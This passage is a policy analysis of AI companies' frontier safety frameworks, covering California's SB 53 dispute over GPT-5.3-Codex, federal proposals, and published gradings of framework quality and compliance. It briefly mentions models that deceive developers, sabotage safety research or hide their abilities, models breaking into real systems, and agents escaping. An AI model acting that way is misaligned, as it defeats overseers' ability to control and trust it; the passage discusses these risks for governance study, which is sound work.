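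The disputed safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that the "High" rating alone triggered them. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only when the cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It cited indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

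OpenAI acknowledged that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and said it had clarified it in the model's system card. Calvin replied that the rule didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

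The critics have the better argument about the wording. Someone who read that a "High" cyber rating called for safeguards against misalignment would not have expected the system card for the first affected model to add another condition. OpenAI's interpretation may still have been sincere, and it makes some technical sense, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer opportunities to cause harm on its own.

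SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception doesn't cover the separate duty to comply with the framework. A court could therefore accept that OpenAI honestly believed it had complied and still find a violation.

OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by changing the rule first. SB 53 would have required it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but not to keep the stricter rule. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law as a very low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as the company follows the plan and doesn't lie about it.

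There appears to be no public finding on the allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean OpenAI has been cleared. The same complaint would be harder to bring now, because OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, does not contain the disputed rule.

General law may prove as useful as SB 53 against a company that breaks its promises. State attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), sent on 4 August, that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer-protection law. They cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Consumer-protection law can apply to misleading promises whatever a company calls the document that contains them, although the letter doesn't establish any violation.

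### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation across the industry.

The accord is stricter than SB 53 on outside checks, since California doesn't require an auditor. It also includes Meta, which has not signed the EU Code. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Company A would face criticism for ignoring the accord's auditor provision, while it could face a penalty for breaking a promise in its California framework.

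The accord could still affect published policies indirectly. If a company wrote the accord's provisions into its SB 53 framework, it would have to comply with them or publish a change. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might also violate the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Readers can therefore judge how seriously a signatory takes the accord by checking whether its SB 53 framework includes the accord's terms.

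### Federal proposals

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53, and companies, lawmakers and campaigners disagree about what one should require. The simplest option is to apply California's approach nationwide. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require large developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, would protect whistleblowers, and would make it illegal to lie about compliance. Such a law would change little for companies that already comply with SB 53, but it would reduce the risk of conflicting state rules.

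ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency isn't enough if the government learns that a catastrophe is underway or imminent, because federal experts would need legal authority to respond quickly. Soares reported that after the Hugging Face attack, some lawmakers proposed requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models when faced with severe risks. Under such a law, a published policy would need a working shutdown procedure, and a company couldn't defend itself by saying its own policy let it continue.

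Amodei went further in November 2026, with five principles for federal legislation. He offered them as an early outline, so their effects would depend on the details, but each would probably change what a policy has to contain:

- **Risk assessment requirements.** A company would have to support its conclusions about risk, and thezvi reads the proposal as including independent audits of the reports. A policy could no longer consist mainly of descriptions of process.
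- **Testing and auditing.** Statements that a company "may" consult outsiders would give way to duties to do so.
- **Embedded evaluators.** A policy would need to set out evaluators' access and their right to publish, which companies currently negotiate one agreement at a time.
- **Speed limits.** A threshold for automated AI research would trigger limits on how companies use models to build better ones, as well as reports about that use.
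- **Pacing the frontier.** If the rules bound every leading developer, a company would have much less reason to make its promises depend on competitors.

thezvi supports stronger rules but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta, or even Anthropic, would find difficult to game. His doubt applies to published policies generally. A law can require a section on every important risk, but a company can fill each section with careful wording that commits it to nothing. Someone outside the company must also have the power to reject an inadequate answer.

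Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, could matter more than any of these requirements. SB 53 states that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. A weak federal law that pre-empted SB 53 could remove California's penalty for breaking a framework without imposing its own. American companies' policies would then be voluntary again at home, though signatories would still have obligations in Europe.

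Amodei says a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. A separate Anthropic proposal would let federal law pre-empt state law only if Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the measures Anthropic recommends, and only for the specific functions those rules cover.

This position is hard to reconcile with a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that later leaked. thezvi described the bill as stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He thought it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would override. Calvin objected that it seemed to make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's AI systems. According to thezvi, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

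SB 53 already contains a narrower way to avoid duplicate rules. California can let a developer follow a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and breaking the federal standard then violates state law. Congress could use the same approach for safety frameworks, so that a company would file one document and still have a legal duty to comply with it.

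Amodei also wants companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. This would partly solve the problem of Company A, whose vague framework might satisfy SB 53. If its model helped cause a disaster, a court could still ask whether a reasonable company would have had the model tested.

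## How published policies have been graded and whether companies kept them

California can penalize a company for breaking its framework, but it doesn't judge whether the framework is any good. Researchers and campaigners have tried to judge that. Whether a policy is well written, whether the company follows it, and whether following it reduces risk are separate questions. A company can easily follow a vague policy, and it can faithfully follow a precise one that guards against the wrong danger.

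### A rubric for grading policies

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators.

| Criterion | Question for the grader | Example of an indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the policy keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Evidence, for example from experiments, that its measures work |
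| Robustness | Does it allow for mistakes and surprises? | Safety margins |
| Feasibility | How hard are the promises to keep? | Enough time, money and skilled staff |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Rewards and penalties for the staff who carry them out |
| Empowerment | Can those staff do their jobs? | Protection from interference, for instance by the product team |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the promises and the reasons for them? | Clear wording |
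| External scrutiny | Do outsiders check the policy? | Audits of how the company carries it out |

Each criterion gets a grade from A to F. An A means the policy could improve only marginally and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the policy meets the core of the criterion but has notable gaps, and an F means almost every part needs work.

Alaga and colleagues graded five hypothetical policies as examples, but no real ones. They suggest using the rubric in a survey of experts, a Delphi study, or an audit with access to confidential information. In a Delphi study, experts grade the policy, read each other's anonymized reasons, discuss them and then revise their grades. An audit seems necessary to grade compliance and empowerment, because a published document can't show whether a company rewards staff for stopping a launch.

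A strength of the rubric is that a company's credibility grade doesn't depend on what other companies do. Alaga and colleagues point out that the ideal policy might be to train no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. So a company could follow every current best practice and still deserve a poor grade.

The rubric doesn't weight the criteria, a limitation its authors acknowledge. The criteria can conflict, since an ambitious promise may raise the grade for credibility and lower the one for feasibility. Two graders could therefore agree on all seven grades and still disagree about which company has the better policy.

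### SaferAI's scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% if it gives sparse details, and 100% if it is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will".

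Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A policy that combined the best-scoring text on every criterion would get 54%, a figure SaferAI calls the "peer ceiling". This is probably the study's most useful number, because some company has already written each of those commitments. It is less clear that a leading developer could keep them all. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and SaferAI acknowledges that such companies may be under less pressure to do what they have written.

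In governance, the median score is 20% and the peer ceiling is 75%, so good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, the median is 17% and the ceiling is only 39%, which may mean that nobody yet knows how to do it well. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

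These percentages measure what a company has written down. A company that set a capability threshold far too high would still get credit for having one, and a score of 34% doesn't mean that a policy removes a third of the risk. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. G42 may well deserve its place, but a policy is likely to fit a marking scheme better if the markers helped write the policy.

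### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The institute chose seven outside experts, who graded the domains they knew about and decided how much each indicator counted. The institute then averaged their grades. The index uses evidence up to 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July.

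No company got more than a C+ overall. The table shows the five companies that both SaferAI and the index assessed and that had published a framework.

| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | Index grade for safety frameworks | Overall index grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C in the index's table, C+ in its text |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
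| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Both assessments rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest, but they are not fully independent, which weakens the confirmation. The index's framework domain uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, although the panel did its own grading.

Some grades also reflect things other than the quality of a policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, partly because reviewers gave them credit for their safety teams. Indicators in another domain include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe.

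### Where the assessors disagree

SaferAI scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas the index put DeepMind clearly ahead. A third assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI explains that it counted only commitments in the framework itself, and that Meta's framework is more explicit about how harm could occur and how Meta will monitor released models. DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, with wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other assessments also give credit for safety research and for reports on individual models.

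SaferAI's one-point difference matters little, since the choice between 25% and 50% on a single criterion is often a judgement call. Both companies also updated their frameworks before the index came out. But the disagreement is a good reason to ask what a ranking measures before quoting it. SaferAI's score is more useful for holding a company to its word, and the index is more useful for learning how the company behaves.

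People also disagree about whether AI companies should have to meet standards from older industries. SaferAI argues that the public may expect similar assurance from any company whose mistakes could be catastrophic, and that measures such as risk officers and internal audits have long been used in other industries. The main objection is that nuclear engineers had decades to learn from accidents, while some of SaferAI's criteria require estimates of probability and severity that nobody knows how to make for AI. SaferAI accepts that its benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural for such a young field.

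SaferAI is right about what the public is entitled to expect, but its criteria can reward form over substance. For example, the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and a company could raise its score by appointing one without changing who decides on a launch. Having a safety case likewise did not prevent the crash of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

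*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reached a harsher verdict by a different method, affordance theory, which describes what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for particular people. A speed bump discourages a driver from going fast, while a locked gate refuses entry. Similarly, a policy can request or demand an action, and it can encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow something that a person wants to do. Only "demand" and "refuse" leave the person no alternative.

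Coggins and colleagues examined how OpenAI's April 2025 policy affects the chief executive or their designee, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Some of their main classifications depend more on interpretation than others.

| What the text provides | How Coggins and colleagues classify it | Room for another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group | Allows the chief executive to bypass the group; refuses the group any power to block | Very little |
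| Leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and the board committee oversees these decisions | Allows rejection; requests accountability to the board | Some, since oversight can be strong or weak in practice |
| The board may reverse a decision or require a different one | Requests intervention | A lot, since this is a real power, whether or not the board uses it |
| The framework no longer has "low" and "medium" levels | Encourages the release of models at the "medium" level without more safeguards | A lot, since the 2023 version already permitted such releases, so "allows" seems closer |

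They also compared the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 categories. In the framework, by their count, OpenAI requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in three more, and only allows evaluation in the other 18. The count describes the framework fairly, but it is a weak criticism of a narrow document, because the 18 categories include environmental harm and unequal performance across groups, which companies usually handle elsewhere.

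They give three main reasons for concluding that the framework guarantees no mitigation at all. First, the text never requires an evaluation. Second, the chief executive appoints the advisory group, controls its resources and can act without it, while the board's check on the chief executive is only a request. Third, the framework is, materially, "nothing more than a PDF file".

The last point applies equally to any voluntary policy, however strict, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's is a bad one. The point about the chief executive is much stronger because it's based on OpenAI's own wording. The Future of Life Institute likewise recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the advisory group.

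The conclusion depends partly on treating discretion as the absence of a commitment. The right to overrule advisers doesn't cancel OpenAI's promise not to deploy a "High" model without sufficient safeguards. If the chief executive released such a model while admitting that its safeguards were inadequate, OpenAI would have broken that promise. But leadership also decides whether the safeguards are adequate and can accept the residual risk, so it would rarely have to admit that. The framework therefore commits OpenAI to mitigation without guaranteeing that it will happen.

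For example, SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight, citing the same sentence that Coggins and colleagues classify as a request. SaferAI checked whether the board has the power to step in, while Coggins and colleagues checked whether anything requires it to. Both readings are accurate, and a company could satisfy both by requiring the board's approval before any release that its safety advisers opposed.

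### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Grading a policy's text doesn't show whether the company follows it. The most public dispute about whether a company did so concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At Seoul, Google pledged to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", as Transformer quotes it. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, anyone could use the model for free from 25 March 2025, before Google had published anything about safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because the company considered the release "experimental".

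On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of Google's promises at Seoul and to the US government. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after free access began. In it, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. According to Fortune, the card was six pages long and a governance expert called its safety information "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

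*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

The Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models, so Google can argue that it didn't miss one. But the text doesn't exempt experimental releases either, and calling a model experimental doesn't protect the public if everyone can use it. The critics have the better argument about the purpose of the promise, because a safety report is much less useful once people have been using the model for three weeks.

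However, Google probably didn't break DeepMind's framework. SaferAI found that the version it scored doesn't commit DeepMind to publishing evaluation results. A company can therefore follow its own policy and still fall short of what it promised to governments.

### Missed deadlines and rewritten promises

In the clearest case of a missed promise, six Seoul signatories didn't publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline. The Future of Life Institute found that two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still hadn't published one in June 2026. Mistral might have a framework that isn't public, because it has signed the EU Code, under which companies send the full text to the AI Office. Only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

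xAI met the deadline with a draft. SaferAI reports that the draft contained specific capability thresholds and that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, in August, no longer included those thresholds. xAI could say that a draft binds nobody. That defence doesn't cover the missing model card, though, since xAI released Grok 4 without one despite having committed to share its evaluation results.

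The final version also changed many of the draft's commitments from "would" to "may". For example, the draft committed xAI to notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, while the August text allows it to do so.

When Google DeepMind rewrote its policy in September 2025, it said it had sharpened the definitions of its critical levels, but SaferAI lowered its score because it thought the definitions had become less precise. The earlier text on automated research gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while the new text refers only to "historical rates". DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". SaferAI complained that outsiders can't tell whether a change reflects learning or backsliding unless the company publishes its reason for making it.

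Anthropic's change to its level 3 security standard is harder to classify. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders, on the ground that they added little to the danger. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic didn't break a promise, because its policy allowed amendments and it published this one. But nobody outside the company can tell whether its security would have met the old standard on release day, and a simple count of broken promises would leave this change out.

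Companies sometimes find lapses themselves. In October 2024, after reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. A far more serious lapse was that its biological-weapons filters didn't cover contractors' conversations for almost a year. A review of procedures would easily catch the late evaluations, because the policy set a date, but it would probably miss the gap in the filters unless someone checked where they were running. The allegation that OpenAI broke its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex remains unresolved, so it shouldn't be counted as either a kept or a broken commitment.

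### The White House commitments as a comparison

Companies had made an earlier set of eight commitments to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty that covers AI. They looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

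The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%, although Apple had joined only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, so the scores don't show that companies broke 47% of their promises. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about how they protect their model weights. The study does show that two years after the promises, the public couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of them. Frontier safety policies have the same problem wherever they don't require a company to publish evidence.

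### Whether a policy changes what a company does

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they did. This is harder to establish than whether they kept the commitment, because a company may promise only what it already planned to do.

Anthropic's precautionary use of level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 is the strongest candidate for a decision that a policy changed. Without the default rule that required them, a company under commercial pressure might have waited for proof that the model was dangerous. The amendment eight days earlier is further evidence that the policy mattered, because a company has little reason to rewrite a rule that has no effect on it. Still, Anthropic worries about biological weapons more than most companies do, and it might have added similar filters without a policy.

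Comparing companies that have policies with companies that don't wouldn't show whether the policies work, because cautious companies are more likely to write one. Suppose that cautious companies add strong safeguards 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, whether or not they have a policy. If nine in ten companies with policies are cautious, but only one in ten of those without, then 84% of the companies with policies would add the safeguards, compared with 36% of the others. The policies would look very effective even though they had no effect in this example. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed early tended to score higher, which could mean that signing changed them or that the keenest companies signed first.

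A better comparison is between models just above and just below a threshold. If a company applies much stronger safeguards above the threshold while the models' abilities barely differ, the threshold is probably the reason. OpenAI placed o3 just below its "High" threshold in biology and released it without the safeguards for that level. Three months later, it rated ChatGPT agent "High" and released it with those safeguards. This suggests that the threshold made a difference, but ChatGPT agent could also do more on the web, and OpenAI chose the rating itself.

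According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, the year of the Seoul deadline. This is decent evidence that companies write frameworks when they have promised governments to do so by a set date, but it doesn't show that the frameworks affect any launch.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in August 2026 after their models had broken into real systems. Only OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, which suggests that the incidents themselves, rather than the threshold, led to the pauses.

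The best evidence would come from a company's internal records. If they showed a planned launch date, then a finding that the safeguards fell short of the policy, and then a later launch date, it would be hard to deny that the policy contributed to the delay. Embedded evaluators could look for such cases and report how many they found. They should also look for launches that went ahead despite a similar finding, because companies will be more willing to disclose delays than these launches.

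Even a policy that changes a company's decisions might not reduce risk much, because the safeguard it calls for may not work or an attacker may switch to a rival's model. Catastrophes are also too rare to measure a policy's effect by counting them. If a policy cut the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of a decade without one would rise only from about 90% to about 95%, so such a decade would be almost no evidence that the policy had worked. Researchers have to rely on more immediate measures, such as how often skilled testers can get dangerous help from a model and how long a company takes to notice that one of its agents has escaped. Researchers can use these measures to check whether a safeguard works, but to credit the policy, a company would also have to show that it wouldn't have built the safeguard without the policy.
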